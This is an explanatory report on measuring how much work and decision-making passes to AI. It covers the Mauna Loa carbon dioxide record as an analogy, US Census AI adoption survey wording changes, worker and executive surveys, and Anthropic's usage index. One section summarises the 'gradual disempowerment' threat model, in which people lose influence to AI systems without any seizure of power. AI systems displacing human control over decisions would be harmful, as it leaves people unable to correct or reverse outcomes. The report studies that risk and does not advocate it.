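# Measuring how much work and decision-making passes to AI over time

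## What a measurement series for AI delegation would have to capture

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft letters, write computer code, answer customers and, in some firms, set prices or place orders. Statistical offices, AI companies and research groups publish regular figures on this use. Some count the firms that report using AI, while others count the requests people send to a chatbot or measure the share of new software that a model wrote. The spread of AI across people, firms, tasks and countries is called diffusion. Much of the interest in these figures is commercial, but some researchers want to know whether people are passing so much work and so many decisions to machines that they will end up with little say over the economy, culture and government.

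Measuring how much work and decision-making passes to AI involves adoption, delegation and influence, and readers of the statistics often mistake a figure for one for a measure of another. A firm has adopted AI if it uses any at all. It delegates when it hands AI a task or decision to carry out, rather than asking for help along the way. People lose influence when they can no longer change what happens. Climate science offers a useful comparison, because one long series of measurements tracks the main cause of global warming.

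### The carbon dioxide record

In March 1958, Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run a second series there since 1974. The average for 1959, the first full year, was 315.98 parts per million (ppm) (NOAA, 2024). *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, gives the latest annual value as 427.0 ppm for 2025, based on a provisional figure for December. That is a rise of about 35% over 66 years.

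Readings from one mountain can represent the whole atmosphere because carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it, but the site still matters. On a tower in a Wisconsin forest, the reading near the ground rises sharply at sunset, when photosynthesis stops while plants and soil go on releasing the gas. Mauna Loa's observatory sits at 3,400 metres, surrounded by miles of bare lava. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) explains that even there, NOAA counts only hours of "background" air, meaning air that has mixed for days without large additions or removals. It excludes hours when the reading fluctuates and afternoon hours when wind may carry up air from the vegetation below. About 38% of hours in 2014 met these criteria.

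The number would be of limited use without a second step, which turns it into a warming influence. Climate scientists call that influence radiative forcing: the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that follows from a change in the air. For carbon dioxide the approximate formula is

F = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C is the concentration, C₀ the starting concentration and ln the natural logarithm. It appears in the scientific assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the IPCC's *Working Group I* report, with a constant that Myhre and colleagues derived in 1998 from detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the atmosphere. For a doubling, C / C₀ is 2, the logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Separate estimates that the IPCC collected ran from 3.5 to 4.1. Applied to the record itself,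 the rise from 315.98 to 427.0 ppm gives about 1.6 watts per square metre.

NOAA now uses a more elaborate equation that keeps the logarithm. NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026) puts the forcing from carbon dioxide in 2025 at 2.37 watts per square metre above the pre-industrial level, while the simple formula gives about 2.27 for the same concentrations. Neither equation gives the resulting temperature change, which has to be estimated with climate models and is much more uncertain. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025.

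Carbon dioxide also supplied only 66% of the 2025 forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases. To include methane, nitrous oxide and the rest, NOAA converts each gas's contribution into watts per square metre and adds them up. Delegation to AI has no such common unit, so an analyst cannot meaningfully add hours of chatbot use to the percentage of computer code written by AI.

### From access to loss of influence

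Several steps separate the point when a firm can use AI from the point when its people lose control of the outcome. The firms in the table are invented.

| Step | Example firm | What its people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A haulage company's office software gained an AI assistant in an update. Nobody has opened it. | All the work and all the deciding |
| Any use | A bakery owner had a chatbot reword one job advert last week. | Everything else |
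| Intensity | Forty architects consult a chatbot all day and rewrite most of what it produces. | The work, with constant help, and every decision |
| Delegated tasks | An insurance broker runs an AI agent, a system with tools that let it act, which fills in renewal forms and sends them off. | Choose each client's terms and check a sample of the forms |
| Delegated decisions | An online shop's system sets prices and orders stock overnight without anyone's approval. | Set a budget, read the weekly results, switch the system off if they dislike them |
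| Loss of the ability to take decisions back | A food wholesaler dismissed its buyers years ago, and its suppliers now accept orders only from automated systems. | Own the firm and watch the results |

The US Census Bureau uses its business survey to estimate an adoption rate, the share of firms that report any use of AI in a stated period. This rate would not distinguish between the last five of these firms. Intensity of use, or how much AI its users use in hours, tasks or spending, separates the bakery from the architects but would still rank some of the others wrongly. The architects may well spend more on AI in a week than the online shop's pricing system costs in a year, yet they decide everything themselves, while the shop's staff leave thousands of prices to a machine. Firms also need not take the steps in order. The shop may have adopted automatic pricing without any of its staff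 ever opening a chatbot.

Tasks and decisions are harder to separate than the table suggests. The broker's agent has to describe each client's circumstances on a form, and its wording can affect what the client pays. Conversely, if the online shop hired someone to approve three hundred orders an hour, a questionnaire would record a human decision, although the person would have time to do little more than press the button.

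People can delegate decisions and still keep their influence over them. Shareholders do this with managers, because they can read the accounts and dismiss the managers. The online shop is in a similar position as long as someone there could set prices by hand next week. The wholesaler's owners have the legal right to switch their system off, but they have no staff who know the trade and no suppliers who would take a phone call. Their loss is a matter of cost and degree, and one could estimate it by asking how the firm would get through a month without the system.

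Most figures on AI describe what firms or users did in the past fortnight or month. Dependence on AI behaves more like an accumulated stock, since it builds up as firms stop training people and lose the ones who remember how the work was done. Use could level off for years while dependence kept growing, and figures on use alone would miss this growth. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere in a similar way. Global emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, but the observations that Betts and colleagues list show that the Mauna Loa average still rose by 2.52 ppm that year.

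### The gradual disempowerment argument

One wholesaler in this position doesn't threaten human influence in general, since its customers can buy elsewhere. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the same thing could happen to whole societies without any AI system seizing power. Their premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which has limited the damage they could do. This need gives people influence beyond voting and choosing what to buy. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the need shrinks. Firms that insist on close human oversight then lose ground to firms that cede decisions, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As people earn less of the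 income and pay less of the tax, they have less influence as customers and citizens. Losing influence in one sphere also weakens them in others, for example when companies use their profits to shape regulation. All this may happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Eventually, people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps could not even feed themselves.

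The premise has some support. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the present economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. They also cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This evidence shows that the economy depends on people more clearly than it shows what would happen if that dependence ended. Norway has drawn large oil revenues and remained a democracy. Governments in rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and the law protects their claims.

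The disagreement is about whether votes, laws and property rights would hold once hardly anyone's work was needed. Pensioners don't work, but they live in countries that still need other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to work out what to legislate and even what existing law meant. There is no clean historical test, because every state so far, including the most repressive, has needed people to staff its police and offices.

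Familiar economic statistics could look healthy for most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In a milder form of it, output grows fast and people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so a government that tracked output and pay would see favorable figures until late. The paper proposes indicators that measure human influence more directly, though it concedes that many of the systems in question lack an outside reference point to measure them against.

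### Why an adoption rate stops being informative

Adoption rates have a weakness that follows from simple arithmetic. The spread of a new technology often resembles a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here S is the share of households or firms that have the technology at time t, t₀ is the time when half of them have it, and k sets how fast it spreads. The yearly increase in S is roughly k × S × (1 − S). It is small at first, when there are few users to copy, largest when half have the technology, and small again when few are left to adopt it.

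The share of homes with electricity becomes a less informative statistic as it nears 100%. Suppose k is 0.2 per year, an invented but reasonable value at which the share takes 22 years to climb from 10% to 90%. The share gains five percentage points a year at the halfway point, slightly less than one at 95%, and about a fifth of a point at 99%, which is too little to distinguish from sampling error in most surveys.

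Electricity use has no such ceiling. By 1960 nearly every home in the United States had a connection, but households kept adding air conditioners, freezers, dryers and computers for decades afterwards. The share of connected homes counts a cottage with two light bulbs the same as a house with electric heating. In the invented example, the share takes about eight years to rise from 95% to 99%. If the average connected home uses 4% more electricity each year, its use grows by 38% in that time. An observer who saw only the share of connected homes would miss this growth and conclude that electrification was over.

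The same could happen with AI, and faster, since a software company can put an AI assistant on millions of office computers with one update. Near the top, the adoption rate would also depend on whether respondents realise that a search engine or a spreadsheet contains AI. While S is small, the logistic curve is almost identical to exponential growth, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from the first few years of data. It may well be below 100%, because some firms will never have a use for the technology.

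Measuring the intensity of AI use, in hours or spending, solves the ceiling problem but doesn't show who makes the decisions or whether anyone could take them back. Similarly, an electricity meter records how much power a household uses, but not whether the household kept a wood stove that would get it through a week without power.

### Five tests for a candidate series

First, the series must measure the same thing over time. In April 2019 NOAA replaced its infrared analyser at Mauna Loa with a laser instrument that works on a different principle. It still measured molecules of carbon dioxide per million molecules of dry air, and it used reference gases of known composition to keep the readings on a common scale. When an eruption cut off the observatory in November 2022, NOAA measured from a neighbouring volcano about 21 miles away until July 2023 and marked the change in the data. Statisticians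 call a jump caused by a new question, method or coverage a series break. AI figures are prone to such breaks because survey respondents' understanding of the term "AI" has changed. Keeping the question's wording fixed does not fully solve this, since a manager who said no in 2019 may have been thinking of robots, while one who says yes in 2026 may be thinking of a chatbot.

A series must also cover the whole of what it claims to describe. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) warns that readings at Mauna Loa may differ from the average at the Earth's surface. NOAA calculates its global mean from remote sites at sea level and excludes high-altitude stations such as Mauna Loa. For 2025 that mean was 425.62 ppm, within half a percent of the Mauna Loa figure. AI use does not even out across firms the way a gas mixes in the wind, so no single company or city can represent the rest. An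 AI company's own records cover only its own customers. If those customers move to a rival, the records will show a decline even if total use has not fallen.

A measure of AI delegation needs room to rise until it reaches the outcome of concern. Atmospheric carbon dioxide, at 427 parts per million, is nowhere near a ceiling. A percentage has a ceiling but can still be suitable if reaching 100% would itself be the outcome of concern, as with the share of a country's large corporate loans that AI approves without human review. An adoption rate is unsuitable because it can reach 100% while people still make every important decision.

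The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide figures are hard to dispute because Scripps and NOAA measure them independently. They use different analysers and different rules for selecting background air, and Scripps has always kept its own calibration scale. Their monthly averages for 1974 to 2019 differed by 0.07 ppm on average, as Tans and Thoning report. For May 2026, UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives 432.00 ppm from Scripps and 432.3 from NOAA. The most detailed logs of AI use belong to the companies that sell the systems, which have a commercial interest in what the logs show. An independent check would need a second party with access to the same records or another way to measure the same quantity. Two surveys with different questions can't provide that check, because nobody can tell whether a gap between their results comes from an error or from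 a difference in definition.

The last test is whether the series has a known link to human influence, the counterpart of the logarithmic formula. This link could be a well-tested regularity rather than an equation. For instance, it might be that firms that delegate more than a certain share of their purchasing decisions can rarely resume making them within a year. Without such a link, even a perfect count of delegated decisions would not show whether people had gained or lost influence. The owner of a small firm who hands her bookkeeping and ordering to AI may gain influence because she now has time to steer the business, while a ministry that delegates the same number of decisions may lose the ability to explain its own policy. Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, and at what thresholds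 the loss of influence becomes critical.

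## Surveys of businesses and workers

Every two weeks since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a sample of American firms whether they use AI. Unlike AI companies' own records, the results come from an organization that doesn't sell AI, and they represent nearly all private employers outside farming. But they measure the share of firms that use AI, not how much work or decision-making those firms pass to it. The Bureau has also changed its question twice in three years, which makes the results harder to compare over time.

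### How the Census Bureau counts firms

The question is part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short questionnaire about sales, staffing, prices and prospects. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample is about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divided into six panels of about 200,000. One panel receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks for a year. A company with many branches answers once for all of them, and the survey excludes freelancers with no employees.

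Most firms do not reply to the survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) gives an average response rate of about 16% for the first months that the survey asked about AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives a later rate of around 10%. Each round in late 2025 still drew about 20,000 replies, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note. The Bureau weights the replies to match the country's mix of firms by state, sector and size.

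These weights cannot correct for a difference in response rates between AI users and other firms of the same size in the same trade. If, hypothetically, users were one and a half times as likely to reply, a true rate of 18% would appear as about 25%. The bias could also run the other way, for instance if firms busy installing new systems ignored questionnaires. A constant bias would distort the level of the series more than its direction, but the bias may have changed as the response rate fell from 16% to 10%.

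Until autumn 2025 the question specified a two-week period, followed by "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It included examples such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition, and firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". When the Bureau tested the question in summer 2023, respondents most often had trouble knowing what counted as AI, so the online form links to a definition. Some respondents worked in accounts and knew little about their company's technical plans. Bonney and colleagues also expected firms to leave out incidental use and AI hidden in a supplier's software.

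### The series so far

Under the original question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% at the end of February 2024 and about 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed "in producing goods or services" to "in any of its business functions" in the question, and the next result was 17.3%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists every value since then.

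| Wording of the question | Two-week periods covered | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 to autumn 2025 | 3.7% | about 10% |
| AI in any business function | 3–16 November 2025 to 21 September–4 October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | from 5–18 October 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |

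Results from a single round are noisy, partly because a different panel answers each time. The rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% within two weeks in early 2026 and was back at 18.9% a month later. Allen therefore averages four rounds. An average of six covers every panel once, and the software developer Simon Willison used a six-round average in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) to compare firms by size. By that measure, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by early October 2026. The rate declined with firm size to 21.1% among firms with five to nine employees, but was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among the very smallest.

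The third wording stems from President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The Bureau changed its questionnaire starting with the collection that began on 19 October. It added a reminder that SI was formerly called AI, and it gave a longer list of examples, such as customer service agents and pricing software.

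The answers shifted after the change of name, which alone should not have affected them. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one round, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established the cause, but the rise in "do not know" is far too large to be sampling error. The Bureau keeps "do not know" in the total, so its published adoption rate fell slightly, but among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Whether measured AI use rose or fell that fortnight therefore depends on how one treats the firms that were unsure.

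### The case for the broader question

The Census Bureau has publicly explained the 2025 change only briefly. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) says that the original question concerned the production of goods or services, not simple tasks like drafting emails, and that the Bureau revised it to cover any business function. On the day of the change, the Bureau also began asking extra questions about 15 separate functions, from finance to legal compliance, and the broader wording suits them.

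There was good reason to revise the old wording, which left out manufacturers that used AI only in accounting or advertising. It was also unclear, because respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as producing a service. In a consultancy, nearly all office work could qualify. Consistent with this, Allen found that after the change the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where most office work had presumably not counted before.

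Bonney and colleagues argued in 2024 that the old, narrower question picked up direct and significant uses of AI, which matter most if the technology is to transform the economy. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, warns that a definition can be too broad as well as too narrow. Under the new wording, a bakery counts as an AI user if it has used a chatbot to reword one job advert. The old question was arguably more useful for studying how much firms depend on AI, although it did not measure dependence either.

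The Bureau could have kept both. One more yes-or-no question would have added a few seconds to a form that takes about nine minutes.

### What goes wrong when the lines are joined

Measured under one wording of the question, the adoption rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, an increase of 42% in 46 weeks. If all the published values are treated as one series despite the change of question, adoption appears to rise from 3.7% to 25.0%, nearly sevenfold in three years, and to more than double between September 2025 and September 2026. Most of a year's apparent growth in that series falls in the few weeks around the change.

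An analyst could adjust the old values to match the new wording in two simple ways, which give different results. The new wording raised the rate from about 10% to 17.3%, so the analyst could multiply all the old values by 1.73. The broader rate for September 2023 would then be 6.4%. Alternatively, the analyst could add 7.3 points to every old value, assuming that a fixed group of firms was using AI only outside production, which would give 11.0%. Adoption has roughly quadrupled since 2023 under the first method and a little more than doubled under the second. The old data are not enough to determine which is closer, and the differences between sectors show that no single multiplier fits the whole economy.

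An overlap period, which the Mauna Loa record had and the Census series did not, would have narrowed this down. The Bureau could have sent the old question to a random half of each panel and the new one to the other half. With 10,000 replies to each version, it could have measured the gap between the two results to within about one percentage point in a single round, or slightly less precisely after weighting. Repeating this for six months would have shown whether the gap was widening, as it would if AI was spreading fastest in marketing and administration.

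The extra questions added in November 2025 include separate items on producing goods and providing services. These items cover the previous six months rather than two weeks, so they cannot replace the old question.

The old series ended during an argument about whether adoption had stalled, which made its loss worse. A chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management showed use among the largest firms slipping from about 14% to 12% in summer 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had dropped by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". Under the broader question, use among the largest firms rose from around 30% in early 2026 to around 40% in October, so a lasting stall now looks unlikely. But the question that registered the dip is gone, so it is no longer possible to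 check whether large firms did cut back on AI in production for a few months in 2025.

### Counting firms and counting workers

The headline rate counts every firm equally, regardless of size. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees, which gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 have 5 workers each, and 16% of them use AI. The other 10 have 200 workers each, and 35% of them use it.

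- Firms using AI: (90 × 0.16) + (10 × 0.35) = 14.4 + 3.5 = 17.9 out of 100, or 17.9%.
- Workers at those firms: (450 × 0.16) + (2,000 × 0.35) = 72 + 700 = 772 out of 2,450, or 31.5%.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. These figures are close to the published ones but may not match them exactly.

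The second figure counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, so it is easy to misread as the share of workers who use AI. If such a firm has 200 staff, all 200 count, even if only two of them have ever used a chatbot. If a quarter of the staff at AI-using firms in the invented economy used AI themselves, only 7.9% of all workers would be users.

Firm counts can also hide large changes. Allen's figures show that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers. If every such firm not yet using AI started tomorrow, the headline rate would rise by about half a percentage point, which is less than it often moves between two survey rounds. The employment-weighted rate would rise by roughly 33 points, assuming that users and non-users in this group are of similar average size. Tracking any widespread loss of human control over economic decisions requires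 the employment-weighted rate, because a few thousand large companies set prices, wages and terms for much of the economy.

### What firms use AI for

About 117,000 businesses answered the Bureau's second AI supplement, a set of extra questions asked in winter 2025–26. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. The smallest shares used it in distribution, production and sourcing. Most AI users (57%) were still using it in three business functions or fewer.

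The Bureau also asked whether employees used AI in their work, and found that they did in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. In firms whose employees used generative AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request, the most common uses were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Some firms whose employees used AI reported no AI use in the business itself, and some firms that reported business use had no employees using it for their tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, AI therefore enters firms both when management installs it and when employees take it up on their own.

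One item in the supplement comes close to measuring delegation. Firms answering the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) could report that AI had performed a task previously done by an employee, improved a task that an employee still performed, or introduced a new task. Those that had replaced tasks then said whether the number was small, moderate or large.

Few firms had handed much work to AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of AI-using firms used it only to support employees' tasks, and 91% used it at least partly for this. Goldschlag reports lower shares from the same research, with 44% of AI-using firms using it to support tasks, 10% to replace them and 11% to create new ones. The higher percentages probably leave out firms that saw no effect on tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% said they had replaced only a small number. Based on Goldschlag's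 10%, about 1.8% of all US firms had handed any employee tasks to AI, and about 0.5% had handed over more than a few.

These numbers suggest that American firms had delegated little by early 2026, though the question misses some delegation. A company that has used AI for bookkeeping since it was founded has replaced nobody, because no employee ever kept its books. The question also doesn't distinguish between replacing a clerk who copied invoices and replacing a manager who approved them. It will become less reliable over time, too. Goldschlag points out that the longer firms use AI, the harder they find it to separate its effects from everything else, and after ten years few managers will remember which tasks employees "previously" did.

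According to the supplement, firms that used AI in many functions and spent money reorganising around it were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Widespread use by individual workers had no such link once the analysis controlled for the other two factors. Only 2% of firms reported any reduction, and a correlation within one winter does not establish a cause. But the pattern would make sense if installing AI in a function shifted work to machines more often than letting staff consult a chatbot did.

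### Asking workers and executives

Workers report far more AI use than the firm count implies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming developed the Real-Time Population Survey, which 5,000 to 6,000 people answer each quarter. In November 2025, about 41% answered yes to the main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", up from 31% a year earlier.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty goes to senior executives. In the same month, 1,032 of them reported which of seven technologies their firms used, including robotics and machine learning. Firms that used at least one of the seven employed 78% of workers, and firms that used large language models to generate text employed 54%.

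| Who answers | What a "yes" means | Rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census) | The firm used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms, 32% by employment |
| Businesses (Census supplement) | Employees used AI for work tasks in the past six months | 23% of firms, 41% by employment |
| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | The person uses generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |
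| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | The firm generates text with a large language model | 54% by employment |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | The firm uses any of seven AI technologies | 78% by employment |

Allen thinks most of the variation comes from whom each survey samples and what it counts. Large firms use AI more, and nearly 90% of the businesses in the Census survey have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 38% in the executives' survey. But firm size explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points separating it from the executives' 78%. The remaining 46 points must have other causes. One may be the list of technologies in the executives' survey, because an executive who does not think of a warehouse robot as AI may tick "robotics" when it appears on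 a form.

Allen mentions that the executives may also know more about their companies than whoever fills in the Census form, or feel pressure to sound up to date. Lack of knowledge among Census respondents cannot alone explain much of the difference, since only 10 to 11% of firms answered "do not know" in late 2025. Even if all of those firms used AI, the Census rate would have been below 30%.

The workers' figure is the hardest to reconcile. It shows 41% of workers using AI, while 32% work at firms that report using it. If firms counted any employee's use as their own, the first share could not be higher than the second. Many people must therefore use AI at firms that answer no, perhaps because managers don't know or don't regard a secretary's chatbot as something the business does. The worker survey covers households, so it can also reach teachers and civil servants, whose employers are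 outside the Census sample.

When the Bureau asked directly about employees' tasks, the employment-weighted rate was also 41%. This match is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the two surveys could agree exactly only if every worker at those firms used AI.

### Europe's survey and the St. Louis Fed's explanation

*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a St. Louis Fed paper by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors, offers a different explanation of the gap. It starts with Europe, where Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Firms see a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and natural language generation, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose, and for which purposes. About 21% of the EU firms that used AI applied it to production, compared with 35% for marketing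 and sales and 31% for organising business processes.

The authors argue from European data, in which a country's share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times its share using it in production. The old Census question covered only use in production, which about 7% of American firms reported in early 2025. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34% of firms there would have been using AI for some purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands. Worker surveys at the time found that 35 to 40% of workers used AI on the job. The authors conclude that the apparent disconnect between workers and firms was "mostly illusory".

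The Bureau had already changed its wording when the authors published this estimate, and they cite the jump in reported use as their clearest evidence. The jump supports the estimate only in part, because the rate rose to 17% rather than 34%. They calculated that the old question's October 2025 rate of 10% implied a broader rate of 45.4%, so the new wording produced about 7 of the 35 extra points. The authors show that Europe's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees makes little difference. They suspect that the list of technologies matters more, and note that the Bureau's supplements, which have asked about more technologies and functions, found higher rates than its single question. This explanation is plausible, and the executives' survey also suggests it. If it is right, the reported rate of AI adoption can more than double depending on whether a form helps respondents remember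 what they use.

The St. Louis Fed estimates that about 4% of firms in the EU as a whole used AI in production. The fivefold ratio between use for any purpose and use in production implies that around a fifth of European firms with at least ten employees used AI for some purpose, close to the American rate under the broader question. Before the rewording, a comparison of firm surveys would have put Europe well ahead of the United States, while surveys of workers put it behind. Naming particular technologies should make Eurostat's series less sensitive to changing ideas of what "AI" means, but the list must change when a new technology arrives, which creates another break in the series.

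### How much people use it

The Real-Time Population Survey gives some indication of how intensively workers use generative AI, as well as how many use it. In November 2025, 41% of workers used it for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day.

Estimates of daily use vary enough to support opposite conclusions about whether it is growing. Allen reports that it grew by about a third in the year to November 2025, from roughly 9% to 12%. Mint, citing the same researchers' tracker, reported almost no growth between August 2024 and August 2025, from 12.1% to 12.6%. If both used the same base, daily use fell by a quarter between August and November 2024 and then recovered, which is hard to believe. More likely, the samples of about 5,000 people are too small, or their makeup varies too much, to compare daily use reliably from year to year. A separate survey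 by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that generative AI use at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025, a drop that doesn't appear in any of the other series.

The available figures on hours of AI use come mainly from executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the largest group, 35%, used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29% used it for one to five hours.

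Hours of AI use would make a better long-run series than adoption rates because they have much more room to rise, but they have a serious flaw as a measure of delegation: they can fall as AI takes on more of the work. An accountant who spends three hours preparing a tax return with a chatbot reports three hours. If an AI agent prepares the return next year after two minutes of instructions, the accountant reports two minutes. To capture this change, a survey would have to ask what people no longer do themselves, which they may find hard to estimate.

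Goldschlag notes that the Bureau plans to ask firms about their AI expenses in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The survey's results come out slowly, and in mid-2026 the latest available were for 2023. Private card-payment records provide faster but narrower evidence on AI spending.

### Firms' plans and what followed

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If the answers proved reliable, they would give early warning of a change in the pace of adoption. Goldschlag found one instance of this, when expected use began to climb faster in August 2024 and actual use followed at the beginning of 2025.

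*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' plans to use AI with their later use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first lower than firms expected, then higher, and has recently been close to their expectations. The Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* gives the average error as less than 2 percentage points. For much of the period, however, the adoption rate was below 6%, so an error of 2 points would have been more than a third of the rate.

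A fairer test is whether the plans predicted use better than assuming no change. The trade publication TechInformed reports two of the comparisons. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that use would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Assuming no change would have been almost as accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, when below 18% of firms used AI, just over 20% expected to use it within six months. Just over 21% did so by the second quarter of 2026, so the plans were clearly more accurate than assuming no change.

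All these comparisons use totals, so the forecast would look perfect if 3% of firms planned to start and did not, while a different 3% started without having planned to. Because the same firms answer every twelve weeks, the Bureau could follow each one and find out how often firms carry out their plans.

Plans to hand over work are harder to check than plans to use AI. Highfill and Samuels studied firms that adopted AI in 2016–2018 and told the Bureau why. In industries where many of these firms wanted to automate employees' tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly relative to other industries in later years. The AI systems of that period were much weaker than today's, and industry totals may be too coarse to show changes within firms. More recently, executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% on average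 over the next three years, while employees in a parallel survey expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

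## Usage, spending and computing records

Surveys depend on what managers and workers remember, and on what they think counts as AI. AI companies have records of users' requests, and some publish statistics on what people ask for. Unlike the Census Bureau's adoption question, these records can show whether a user wanted help with a task or handed over all of it. But each company's records leave out its rivals' customers, and the statistics often cover only one product at a time. Figures on payments and computing cover more of the market, but they show how much AI people buy or run, not what they use it for.

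### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published the Anthropic Economic Index since early 2025. The data come from Claude.ai, a chat product for individuals, and from Anthropic's API (application programming interface), through which companies and developers connect their own software to Claude. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from one week in November 2025. The API sample excludes customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

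A version of Claude answers fixed questions about each sampled conversation, and the researchers see only the combined results. The privacy system used for this, Clio, dates from 2024, according to the notes to *aieconindex*, an R-universe software package for downloading the Index.

One of the fixed questions is which work task the conversation resembles. The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that lists the typical duties of each occupation. More than 3,000 of these tasks appeared on Claude.ai in November 2025, and the most common, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of conversations. Conversations are matched by the kind of task, whatever the person's job, so a teenager repairing a home-made game counts towards a programmer's task. For this reason, Anthropic also classifies the purpose of each conversation. In that sample, 46% were for work, 35% were personal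 and 19% were for coursework.

The privacy rules make the classifier hard to check. When Anthropic added new measures in January 2026, a researcher compared Claude's answers with their own on a small set of chats whose users had given permission by sending feedback. For the API, the team used internal and artificial data. Anthropic calls the new measures "directionally accurate", meaning a higher score usually reflects more of what is being measured, even if the number itself is off. Outsiders can download and recalculate the totals but cannot relabel the conversations.

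Another question is how the user and Claude worked together. Anthropic groups the five interaction types into two classes. The examples are invented.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth | Orders a reference letter for a tenant | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reports back as needed | Pastes in error messages until a script runs | Automation |
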